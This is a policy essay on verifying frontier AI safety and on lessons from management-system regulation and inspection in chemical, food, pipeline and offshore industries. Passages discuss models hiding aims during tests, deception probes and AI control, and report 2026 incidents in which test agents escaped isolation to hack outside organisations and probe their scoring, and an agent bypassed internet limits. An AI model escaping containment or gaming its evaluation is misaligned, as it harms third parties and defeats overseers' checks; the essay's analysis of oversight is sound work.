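The testers could discover the autumn model's hacking ability by watching it hack. Showing by testing that a model has no hidden aims is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that tests of behaviour cannot show this, however well people design them. A model that conceals an aim during tests produces the same results as a model without the aim. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests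 and may then behave differently.

Seth and Sankarapu think testing is enough to show that a model has a certain ability, or to set bounds on its bias. But they object when officials treat a clean test record as proof that a model is not deceptive.

Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as well. A linear probe is a simple statistical test meant to detect deception from the pattern of activity in the network. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Another technique alters the activity of particular components to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They would also compare the model before and after safety training, and trust the result only if all three kinds of evidence agreed.

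Seth and Sankarapu admit that these methods are not mature enough to settle the matter. Outside evaluators rarely get the access they need, and secure facilities can't yet run the full set of checks on the largest models. A probe might also give consistent results while detecting something other than deception. They call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and it is a serious one.

Seth and Sankarapu's claim about what governance "demands" is weaker than their claim about tests. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish and follow a framework, but not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. They nevertheless classify the act as presuming evidence that independent evaluators can't currently obtain. They recognise that a company can satisfy the letter of a law without such proof, and say they are asking what outsiders could verify. Their criticism fits the EU Code better,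 because signatories must determine that the risk is acceptable before they proceed.

Inspectors can still check a great deal without understanding how a model works internally. They can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, gave the model the right tools for them, and released the same version it tested. They can read the red team's findings and ask who dealt with each one. They can compare the final report with the first draft to see whether a manager removed a warning. OSHA's inspectors do much of their work this way.

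In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety and law researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give a further reason to look at process. They object that safety cases for frontier AI often depend on tests of the finished model. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. By the same logic, an AI developer should be able to show how it chose its training methods and what it changed when it saw a warning sign. The researchers also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

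A check on process will catch carelessness, but a careful company with a deceptive model could pass it. Seth and Sankarapu say they might change their minds if oversight bodies routinely accepted evidence of good process as sufficient support for claims about catastrophic risk. That condition seems too easy to meet, because officials can accept weak evidence. A better test would be whether companies with good processes turned out to have fewer hidden problems.

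Chemical inspectors face a similar limit, since they can't easily tell whether a team overlooked a hazard. But an AI model, unlike a reactor, may behave better when it detects an inspection. Some researchers would therefore rather assume that a model may be deceptive and surround it with controls that prevent serious harm even if it is. An inspector could then test the controls, which is much easier than proving that the model is honest, though this approach depends on the controls working.

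### When the test was the hazard

In the summer of 2026, controls of this kind failed at two leading companies. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scoring them.

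On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Both companies had set up barriers around these tests, though they were misconfigured, so they evidently knew that barriers were needed. It is less clear that they had analysed what would happen to other people if the barriers failed. A company might isolate a test only to stop the model from looking up the answers, and a barrier that is adequate for that may be far too weak to protect other people. The published frameworks mostly treat tests as a way of measuring danger, and their security measures focus on preventing theft of the model. The companies' internal analyses may have gone further, but they are not public.

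Campos and colleagues had already described this hazard in February 2025, writing that AI can cause harm throughout its development, unlike an aircraft, which becomes dangerous once it starts flying. They wanted containment to guard against agents escaping as well as thieves breaking in. Kierans and colleagues made a similar point about development that year.

A chemical plant's hazard analysis team has to consider what would happen if a control failed. If a developer had done the same for a hacking test, one entry in its analysis might have read as follows.

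| Heading | What the team might have written |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Agents reach a system outside the test |
| Causes | A fault in the isolation; agents look elsewhere for ways to raise their score |
| Consequences | A break-in at an organisation that never agreed to take part |
| Existing safeguard | The isolation |
| Recommendations | Have a separate team check the isolation before each run; monitor outside connections independently; name someone who can stop the test at once |

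None of this requires knowing a model's hidden aims. An inspector could ask to see the entry, find out who last checked the isolation, and watch someone stop a test. If there were no entry, the inspector would record that as a finding.

After the incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. But on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). An inspector would want to know what OpenAI had changed since July, and whether anyone had checked that training runs had the same protection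 as tests.

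## Have management-system rules reduced harm in other industries?

Even if frontier developers can do a useful hazard analysis, a law that requires one might not make anyone safer. Coglianese and Crum rest part of their case for management-system rules on studies of food and pollution, which found that such rules reduced common harms that officials could count. The evidence is much weaker for rare disasters, the main target of frontier AI laws. A government-commissioned review of American pipeline rules found no clear benefit. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concluded that claims about the merits of different types of rule are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

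### Toxic chemicals and contaminated juice

Some American states require factories to plan how they will reduce pollution, but let them choose the method and the size of the reduction. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) found that manufacturing plants under such rules cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to take up "source reduction", which means creating less waste in the first place.

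States that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution, such as having stricter inspectors or greener voters. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* partly addresses this by using differences in when states adopted their programmes and what the programmes contained. It reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases. But it covers voluntary schemes as well as legal duties, so it only partly supports management-system rules.

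Both studies rely on plants' own reports. A planning duty might make a plant measure its waste more carefully, so that its reported releases rise while its real ones fall. A plant that expects nobody to check might report lower releases while its real ones rise. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* acknowledges that the direction of the error depends on whether regulators can verify the reports. Weight is also a crude measure of danger, since a factory could appear to improve by replacing ten tonnes of a mild solvent with one tonne of something far more poisonous.

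The best evidence from the food industry is about fruit juice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires juice makers to use a system called HACCP, short for "hazard analysis and critical control point". Using federal records of food-borne illness from 1998 to 2008, Minor and Parrett (2017) estimate in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP* that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year.

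They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change in a group that it does not. For example, if recorded illnesses from juice fell by 600 a year after the rule, while illnesses from similar foods fell by 100, the estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of 500 a year. This is much better than a before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Juice makers had a particular reason to change even without the rule, because outbreaks had already alarmed their customers.

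The FDA estimated that fruit and vegetable juices cause 16,000 to 48,000 illnesses a year, according to Buzby and Crutchfield's *New Juice Regulations Underway*. Preventing 500 would be a cut of between 1 and 3 per cent. That probably understates the rule's effect, because most people with food poisoning never appear in official records, so the true number of illnesses prevented could be many times higher.

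The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* makes a sharper objection: "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." On this view, illnesses fell because the juice was heated, which the FDA could have required directly. The piece adds that the FDA imposed the rule on all juices, although only apple and orange juice were causing problems. The FDA expected recurring costs of $23 million, which, if annual, is between $45,000 and $50,000 for each recorded illness avoided.

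A defender of the rule could argue that a hazard analysis is supposed to lead a firm to the right treatment. Minor and Parrett's estimate can't test this argument because it covers the rule as a whole and doesn't separate the value of the analysis from that of the heat treatment.

### Pipelines

Since 2000, the US federal pipeline regulator has required operators to run "integrity management" programmes, a form of management-system regulation introduced after several disasters in the 1990s. An operator must choose how to check the condition of its pipes, decide which preventive measures to take, and measure how well the programme controls risk. The rule first covered large lines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids. The regulator extended it to gas transmission lines in 2003 and later to local gas networks.

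In 2010, a gas transmission line in San Bruno, California, ruptured and exploded, killing eight people and damaging more than 100 homes. The Department of Transportation then commissioned an evaluation of the integrity management rules. According to the National Academies committee, the April 2016 evaluation found no clear evidence of the expected safety gains, particularly for gas transmission. It attributed the improvements that had occurred to other rules, especially those on preventing damage to pipes.

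This result is disappointing after more than a decade, but it is not conclusive. Many of the statistical analyses were heavily qualified, and the committee did not examine their credibility. The result also does not favour fixed technical rules, because the damage prevention rules are a mixture of the two types.

The rule may also have failed because operators did not carry it out properly. Officials told the committee that many operators still used simplistic risk-assessment methods and could not evaluate their own programmes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found deficient programmes in three severe pipeline accidents from 2010 onwards. It concluded that operators often lacked the necessary expertise, which ranges from materials science to statistics.

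Small gas utilities had the most trouble. They average fewer than two dozen employees, mostly technicians and office staff. The regulator supported a software program for them called SHRIMP (Simple, Handy, Risk-Based Integrity Management Plan), which uses a utility's answers to questions about its pipes to rank the dangers and propose responses. This is sensible help for a utility with few or no engineers. But the usual argument for a management-system rule is that the firm knows its own risks best, and that argument does not apply very well to a firm that needs software to identify them.

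State inspectors received an 11-page checklist for confirming that these utilities had the right documents, while the manual for large interstate gas lines is 132 pages long. A utility could presumably do well on the checklist without making its pipes safer.

### Offshore oil

Norway and Britain adopted management-system regulation offshore much earlier than the United States. Norway changed its rules after a rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. Britain followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 in 1988. A British operator must now submit a safety case for each installation and have it accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Norwegian operators submit similar documents when they apply for consent.

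The most encouraging figure comes from Norway, where the regulator estimated that the risk of major accidents had fallen by about 50 per cent in a decade, according to the National Academies case study, published in 2018. The estimate is based on an indicator that combines incidents such as fires, gas leaks and loss of control over a well, giving them different weights.

The estimate is the regulator's own and has no comparison group. It also depends on the weights, which determine whether an increase in small gas leaks cancels out a fall in well-control incidents. Norway had introduced its system before 1990, long before the estimated fall. Better equipment or more experienced crews could explain some of that fall.

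British and Norwegian officials, company representatives and union officials all told the committee that the new approach had made a major accident less likely. The unions' view carries some weight, since workers were initially sceptical and would be among the first to die in an explosion. But all three groups acknowledged that the effect is hard to measure.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. The United States averaged nearly four offshore deaths a year from 2009 to 2016, while the British sector averaged about 0.7 from 2007 to 2015. But only the American figure includes helicopter crashes, and about a third of the American total comes from the 11 deaths on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. American waters also contain several times as many platforms. American inspectors usually stay for a few hours, whereas British teams of specialists may stay for two or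 three days, so any real difference in safety could come from the inspections as much as from the type of rule.

The American offshore regulator issued its own management-system rule six months after Deepwater Horizon. It soon found that operators tended to adopt standard programmes instead of designing ones that suited their platforms, and seemed more interested in having the documents than in using them. In response, it required outside audits instead of letting operators audit themselves.

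### Why a lower risk of disaster is hard to see

American chemical plants must also manage the risk of accidents that could harm the public. The EPA's counterpart to the OSHA rule is based on a part of the Clean Air Act that Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, class as management-based. Because the law is national, researchers can't compare states that have it with states that don't. They could compare plants that hold slightly more of a chemical than the legal threshold with plants that hold slightly less. But some plants will have reduced their stock to escape the rule, which makes them safer whether or not their management improves.

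Many chemical companies also belong to Responsible Care, a trade association programme that requires managers to assess accident risks, write emergency plans and train staff. If members not covered by the law do much of what it requires, comparing them with companies that are covered will make the law look less effective than it is.

The larger problem is that disasters are rare. Suppose 100 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year. Together they would average one disaster every ten years. If a new rule halved the risk at every plant, they would average one every twenty years. The table shows the chance of having no disasters with and without the rule.

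| Years of records | Chance of no disaster if the rule did nothing | Chance of no disaster if the rule halved the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% |

Officials would therefore learn very little from ten quiet years, because the chance of seeing them would be better than one in three even if nothing had improved. After 30 quiet years they could be fairly confident that something had improved, but even a rule that worked would probably not produce such a long run. A researcher who knew the original risk exactly would need about 200 years of records to have a four in five chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. If the same plants each had ten small leaks a year, a drop from 1,000 leaks to 500 would be obvious within a year.

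A single disaster can be just as misleading. In this example, there is a 22 per cent chance of at least one disaster in the first five years after the risk has halved. If one happened, the public would understandably conclude that the rule had failed.

Before Deepwater Horizon, many observers thought American offshore rules were working well, according to the National Academies committee. President Obama had said weeks earlier that technology had made drilling significantly safer. After the accident, investigators criticised the rules for dealing with hazards one at a time and missing those that arise when people and equipment interact. The committee thought this weakness had been evident in principle before the accident, although it had not appeared in the accident figures.

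### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than any of these industries. If ten developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the expected rate would be one catastrophe per century. At 1 in 100, it would still be only one per decade, and every company would replace its models several times in that decade, so the level of risk would differ from year to year.

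There is no good comparison group either. California's requirement to write a framework took effect for all the large developers at once. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, but their models are usually less capable, so comparing their safety records with those of large developers would show little about the requirement's effect.

The pollution studies offer some support for management-system rules on AI. Factories required to plan found ways to create less waste, although the law didn't tell them how. A duty to search for hazards might similarly make a developer notice that nobody has checked whether its hacking tests are isolated, which would be useful even if nobody could measure the benefit.

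But factories and juice makers had advantages that AI developers lack. A factory manager can weigh the waste to see whether the plan has worked, while a developer gets almost no feedback on whether its plan has made a catastrophe less likely. Juice makers had a proven treatment, pasteurisation, which kills bacteria even if the firm's hazard analysis is mediocre. Developers have nothing as dependable for a model that may have hidden aims.

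Officials could test whether AI rules reduce more frequent harms, such as fraud by users or leaks of personal data. The results would be useful in their own right, but they would be weak evidence that the rules prevent catastrophes, because a company could become very good at blocking scams without improving its protection against model theft.

### Measures that could stand in

When regulators can't count disasters, they can track possible precursors. Several such measures are available for frontier AI, but a company could improve its figures on each without becoming safer.

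| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, such as an agent escaping a test | Which barriers fail, and how often | A low count may mean that nobody is looking or reporting |
| Overdue corrective actions | Whether managers act on warnings | Managers can postpone deadlines or close items without fixing them |
| Share of attacks that get past safeguards | Whether filters and monitoring work | The company may train its safeguards on the test |
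| Dangerous-capability tests done on time | Whether the company follows its plan | Punctual tests may be poor ones |

Near misses are the most informative, because they show a real sequence of failures that stopped short of disaster. The American offshore regulator asked a government statistics agency to run a confidential system for reporting them. Confidentiality matters because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. The National Academies committee heard that fear of liability has kept pipeline operators from sharing safety data with one another and with their regulator. In 2016 Congress mandated a working group to find ways around this.

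Even an honest count of near misses needs rules about what to include. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one near miss, as about 700 (one for each agent that took part), or as none, because the break-in happened. A public tally in June would have missed Anthropic's earlier breaches, which the company had not yet disclosed. If the tally then rose in August, an official might wrongly conclude that safety had got worse.

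Overdue corrective actions are easier to define. Suppose ten of the 40 recommendations made by a developer's red team and auditors are past their deadline, and three months later only two are. Engineers may have fixed the other eight problems, or a manager may have postponed the deadlines. The total also gives every recommendation equal weight, although one late repair to the isolation around a hacking test could matter more than twenty late training certificates.

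Tests of safeguards encourage what the National Academies committee calls "teaching to the test". A developer whose filters must stop 99 per cent of a standard set of attacks can train them on those attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. A safeguard that passes can also cause problems that the test doesn't measure. The committee gives the example of child-resistant packaging, which adults may also be unable to open. Similarly, a filter that blocks every question about viruses would score very well but would also block a vaccine researcher's questions.

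The committee also warns of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where looking is easiest. The number of tests a company has run and the share of staff who have completed a safety course are easy to collect, but neither has much to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Companies collect most of these figures themselves, so they can manipulate or invent them. The committee suggests watching some measures that are not in the rules, which might reveal manipulation. For example, a regulator could compare a developer's near-miss reports with what outside researchers and customers have noticed.

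The National Academies committee thought that, in high-hazard industries generally, such data might be too loosely connected to major accidents to serve as legal limits, but could still help regulators see whether their rules were having an effect. This seems right for AI too. Fining companies for every near miss would mostly teach them to report fewer, but fining them for concealing one would not. An official who sees overdue actions fall from ten to two can pick three of the eight that disappeared and ask an engineer to demonstrate the repairs.

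## What happens when the regulator rarely inspects?

An inspector can ask an engineer to demonstrate a repair only if the inspector visits the plant and knows which repair to pick. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had gone years without such a visit when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005.

### Texas City

The accident happened while operators were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) reported that a distillation tower overfilled because its drain valve stayed closed for more than three hours. The liquid, normally six and a half feet deep (about 2 metres), reached 158 feet (48 metres), while a badly calibrated gauge showed less than nine feet and falling. Liquid spilled into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air, and shot out of the top. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. Everyone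 who died was in or near temporary work trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

OSHA's process safety rule covered the unit, and the Board's investigator Mark Kaszniak thought the accident would probably not have happened if the refinery had thoroughly followed it. BP could not produce a required study, by then 13 years overdue, of whether the tower's pressure relief system was large enough. The refinery had investigated only three of eight earlier releases from the same drum. Its maintenance software let staff close a work order even if nobody had done the repair.

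An inspector who asked for the relief study would soon have learned that nobody could find one. The gap in the hazard analysis would have been much harder to spot. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), neither the original analysis nor its updates considered that the tower might overfill and send liquid out of the drum. The refinery therefore did not treat the tower's level gauge as critical or give it priority for maintenance.

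OSHA made one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals, or arose from inspections of other companies, such as BP's contractors. Unplanned visits are usually shorter and narrower than planned ones. Three workers died at the site in 2004, and OSHA made no planned inspection that year. In the 20 years before the explosion, when at least ten workers died there, OSHA proposed penalties of $270,255 and collected $77,860, or about $3,900 a year.

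The 1998 inspection suggests that more visits alone would not have been enough. The relief study was already six years overdue, and it was still missing seven years later. The inspectors may have looked at other units, overlooked the study, or asked for it and never checked. OSHA had recognised part of the danger in 1992, when it cited a similar blowdown drum at the refinery as unsafe and recommended a closed system with a flare, which would burn off the vapour. The drum on the octane unit still vented to the open air in 2005.

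### Nine inspections in ten years

OSHA inspected much less than it had planned to. Its 1992 enforcement directive described planned inspections that might last weeks or months, led by people with experience in the chemical industry. Each of OSHA's ten regions was to nominate five plants a year. From 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors carried out nine such inspections in the targeted industries, none of them at a refinery. Five of the nine took less than a month. States that run their own workplace safety programmes did another 48, including six at refineries, but Texas relies on federal OSHA.

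Together, these came to about one planned inspection a year for every 500 targeted plants, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected once every 500 years.

An official in OSHA's Houston South office told the Board that his office had the only fully trained and experienced process safety team in the country, with three or four inspectors. Two days after the Board's report came out, OSHA's head said that more than 160 employees were already qualified and that the agency expected to have 280 by August (Snow, 2007, *OSHA to train more refinery inspectors*). Both men could have been right if OSHA's head was counting everyone who had taken the courses and the Houston official was counting only those who had also done the work. Outsiders could not check this because OSHA didn't give the Board the staffing records it asked for.

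Some other inspectorates managed better coverage. Contra Costa County in California had five engineers for 48 plants and inspected each every three years. Britain had 105 inspectors for high-hazard sites, and its specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections of each of the country's nine refineries. Michigan, by contrast, had only two process safety inspectors for 2,800 facilities that could have a chemical catastrophe.

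### Why injury rates missed the danger

Even with the states' help, OSHA has the resources to visit less than 1 per cent of the roughly 8 million workplaces it is responsible for, according to *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. During the 1990s, it began collecting injury figures for individual sites and using them to decide where to send inspectors. Texas City looked good on this measure, with a recorded injury rate a third of the industry average, even though several workers had died there in the year before the explosion.

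Most workplace injuries are things like falls, cuts and strained backs. Handrails, gloves and reminders to drive slowly can prevent many injuries at a refinery, but they won't stop a tower from overfilling. The risk of an explosion doesn't show up in the injury rate until one happens. BP's managers made the same mistake as the regulator. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that their improvements from 2002 to 2005 were mainly aimed at preventing slips, trips and vehicle accidents, while process safety got worse.

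OSHA had known about this problem for years. After the 1989 explosion at the Phillips plant, it told the president that the petrochemical industry had fewer recorded accidents than the rest of manufacturing, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting its priorities. Better information was also available. BP had told the EPA that the refinery's worst possible release of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, could cause serious harm up to 25 miles away, in an area with 550,000 residents. The EPA had not done a planned audit of the refinery either.

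Employers report their own injury rates, so the rates can mislead even an agency that cares only about everyday accidents. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a University of Pennsylvania researcher warned that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that turn out to comply fully ("sheep in wolves' clothing"). It also misses firms that under-report and firms whose hazards have not yet done grave harm.

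In CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*, OSHA's enforcement director, Richard Fairfax, defended the agency's choices, saying it had made a great effort to direct its resources to the right places. This is a fair answer for most of OSHA's work, since most workplace injuries don't come from refinery explosions, but an agency that uses one ranking for every kind of danger will tend to neglect the rare ones.

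### What inspectors found when they came

In June 2007, OSHA launched a special inspection programme for refineries. By the end of 2013, it had inspected 61 refineries and issued 1,288 citations, including 963 under the process safety rule, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015). The process safety citations averaged about 16 per refinery. State agencies inspected another 13 refineries and proposed 262 citations.

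Texas City was therefore probably not a lone bad plant. The citation count doesn't show how dangerous the other refineries were, because a missing signature and an undersized relief valve can each produce one citation. OSHA also left out refineries in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which admit only firms with below-average injury rates, though Texas City suggests that a low injury rate may not show that a refinery is safe. The proposed penalties averaged about $7,200 per citation.

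In 2017, OSHA extended planned inspections to every type of plant covered by the rule. It began choosing plants using the EPA's list, its own past citations, a list of explosives makers and local staff's knowledge of the area. By 2019, it had trained 411 federal and 293 state employees in process safety, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019). The federal staff had taken an average of two courses each, while team leaders needed three courses and six earlier inspections.

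The agency also replaced its original, very long inspections with a changing list of compliance questions, which the Board accepted as an alternative to what it had recommended. Such questions are a sensible way to discover that a relief study is missing, but they are less useful for finding a scenario that neither the plant's staff nor the person who wrote the questions has considered.

### Three thousand plans in a queue

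A regulator can also run out of capacity before it inspects anything. In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. High-risk facilities had to write security plans that met 18 broad standards, covering matters such as fencing, access and computer security, but could choose their own methods. The department had to approve each plan before it could inspect the facility for compliance.

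By November 2011, the department had not approved any of the facilities' plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked into the delay. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) cites an internal memorandum about trouble hiring people with the right skills. Reviewers had no guidance on how to judge a plan, so they treated the broad standards as a list of specific requirements. This defeated the purpose of letting facilities choose their own methods. The department then tried sending each plan to one specialist after another, with a single person checking quality at the end, which was also slow.

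From July 2012, teams of specialists reviewed the parts of each plan at the same time. They had conditionally approved 18 plans by the end of that year. About 3,120 plans were still waiting, and GAO estimated that reviewing them would take another seven to nine years at the 30 to 40 a month officials hoped to reach. The department had spent about $442 million on the programme by then.

The department did much better than this forecast. By April 2015, only about 900 plans remained, and GAO expected the department to finish them within a year, according to Chemical Processing's *Flaws Undermine CFATS Monitoring*. Officials credited a more efficient process, updated guidance and a new case management system. They had also realised that a plan did not have to be perfect before an inspector visited to discuss it. A backlog caused by bad procedures can evidently shrink quickly without a huge increase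 in staff.

The delay still meant that compliance inspections did not begin until September 2013, more than six years after the rule. GAO found that 34 of the 69 facilities inspected by February 2015 had missed at least one deadline in their approved plans. Officials said none of the violations was serious enough for a fine, according to GAO's *Chemical Security 20 Years After the Oklahoma City Bombing* (2015). Almost half of these plants had fallen behind even though they had written the plans themselves, knew that the government had read them and could expect a visit.

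According to GAO, the department had carried out more than 3,500 compliance inspections by May 2018 but still was not evaluating how much they reduced the facilities' vulnerability.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2025), studied this programme and six others for lessons on protecting AI models. It concluded that compliance suffers when a regulator is weak in any of four areas: its leadership and expertise, the requirements it sets, its checks and its enforcement. The chemical programme had requirements but almost no checks for its first six years.

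### When does it pay to comply?

A simple model helps to explain why both visits and expertise matter. A firm that complies only for fear of penalties will do the work properly if

c ≤ p × d × F

where c is the yearly cost of doing the work properly, p is the chance that an inspector comes that year, d is the chance that the inspector recognises a deficiency, and F is the penalty. The right-hand side is the penalty the firm can expect, on average, if it skips the work. Coglianese and Lazer's example of a regulator that catches one offender in ten used a single number for the chance of being caught. Splitting that number in two separates turning up from understanding what is there.

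Suppose a proper hazard analysis, including testing, costs a frontier developer $5 million a year. The first row below uses California's maximum penalty for one violation. The other rows use the EU's maximum penalty, 3 per cent of turnover, for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Penalty (F) | Chance of inspection (p) | Chance of recognising the deficiency (d) | Expected penalty | Does fear of it justify spending $5 million? |
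|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 1 | $1 million | No |
| $600 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | $12 million | Yes |
| $600 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | $3 million | No |

The values of c, p and d and the turnover are invented. In the first row, unless the state can prove five separate violations, the company saves more by skipping the work than it could lose in penalties, so even annual inspections that never miss a deficiency would not make it comply. With the larger penalty, the company complies if inspectors would recognise the deficiency at least one time in twelve.

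F should be the amount a firm expects to pay, which may be far below the legal maximum. OSHA collected less than a third of the penalties it proposed at Texas City before the explosion. If the European Commission usually settled for a tenth of its maximum, the $12 million in the second row would fall to $1.2 million, and the company would no longer have enough reason to comply.

The same formula gives an unrealistically large fine for OSHA before 2005. With one planned inspection a year for every 500 plants, p was 0.002. To make a plant spend $5 million a year on safety, OSHA would have needed the power to fine it $2.5 billion, even if inspectors never missed anything. OSHA fined BP about $21 million after the explosion. This was the largest penalty in OSHA's history until then, but only about 0.1% of BP's $22 billion profit in 2005.

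Firms often comply when the formula predicts that they won't, because it leaves out reputation, liability to victims and professional pride. Many engineers would be ashamed to sign a bad hazard analysis even if no one would read it. After the disaster, BP planned to spend about $500 million a year more on improving its American refineries than it had in 2005, according to CBS News. That increase was far larger than the fine.

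The model also assumes that managers know about a deficiency and choose not to fix it. BP's managers did know about many of the refinery's problems, because the company's own audits had described them. But a fine can't deter managers from overlooking a hazard they have never thought of. In that case, the size of the fine hardly matters, and a good inspector is useful mainly for noticing what the managers missed.

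### Paying for the part that inspectors can see

A firm can pay for the parts of a hazard analysis that are easy to check without paying for the parts that aren't. Suppose the developer needs $500,000 of its $5 million for the documents and $4.5 million for the testing that would make them accurate. Any inspector can tell whether a document exists, but few can tell whether the testing was good enough. The chance of inspection is still 0.1, and either missing documents or inadequate testing could bring the full $600 million penalty.

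| Work | Cost | Chance that the inspector notices if it is missing | Expected penalty for skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the documents | $0.5 million | 0.9 | $54 million |
| Testing properly | $4.5 million | 0.05 | $3 million |

A company that cared only about penalties would write the documents and skimp on the testing, resulting in pro forma compliance. A regulator with unskilled inspectors rewards this choice, and would then see well-kept documents at every company it visited.

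### Two experiments with more inspections

Inspectors usually visit workplaces with problems, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without a visit, which can make inspections look more effective than they were. A fair test requires inspections assigned at random.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent more. The true effect on injuries could plausibly be from 2 to 18 per cent. The study found no sign that inspections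 reduced employment or drove firms out of business.

Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. He also said the study used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that OSHA makes firms keep because inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the firm to fix them. A visit can therefore make recorded injuries rise even as real ones fall.

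The study is slightly weaker than a true randomised trial because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but weren't picked, and had to find matching firms themselves. For this reason, the Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated its evidence as moderate. The result is still fairly convincing, because the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

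*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others. An earlier version of the paper reports that they were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit.

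The main explanation seems to be that the regulator already knew roughly where to look. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits went mostly to plants that polluted less. Using a statistical model of the regulator's behaviour, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections it chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator also reserved costly penalties largely for extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues calculate in the earlier version that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the experimental group as in the comparison group. In the formula, the experiment doubled p for many plants where F was small.

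These results don't really conflict. California drew its random sample from dangerous industries, so it had already done some targeting, and the study compared inspected firms with uninspected ones. In Gujarat, the extra visits added to inspections that the regulator was already targeting at the worst plants.

Both experiments measured harms that happen often enough to count, not rare disasters. Levine's team studied small firms, averaging 34 employees, where an inspector can see many hazards by walking around. The California study could not measure how much the threat of inspection improves behavior at other firms, which is the effect the formula describes.

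### Why skill and targeting can matter more than frequency

In the formula, doubling the chance of a visit has the same effect as doubling the chance that the inspector recognises a deficiency. In practice, the benefit of more frequent visits runs out sooner. Once a firm is visited every year, further visits help only if the inspectors might notice something new, and an inspector who can't judge a capability test in March will probably not be able to judge it in September.

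Suppose an agency oversees ten developers and can afford either ten visits a year by generalists or two by specialists. Suppose also that generalists would recognise a poor analysis in one visit out of 200, and specialists in one out of five, and that the penalty is $600 million. These invented figures give the following results.

| | Chance of inspection | Chance of recognising a poor analysis | Expected penalty |
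|---|---|---|---|
| Ten generalist visits | 1 | 0.005 | $3 million |
| Two specialist visits | 0.2 | 0.2 | $24 million |

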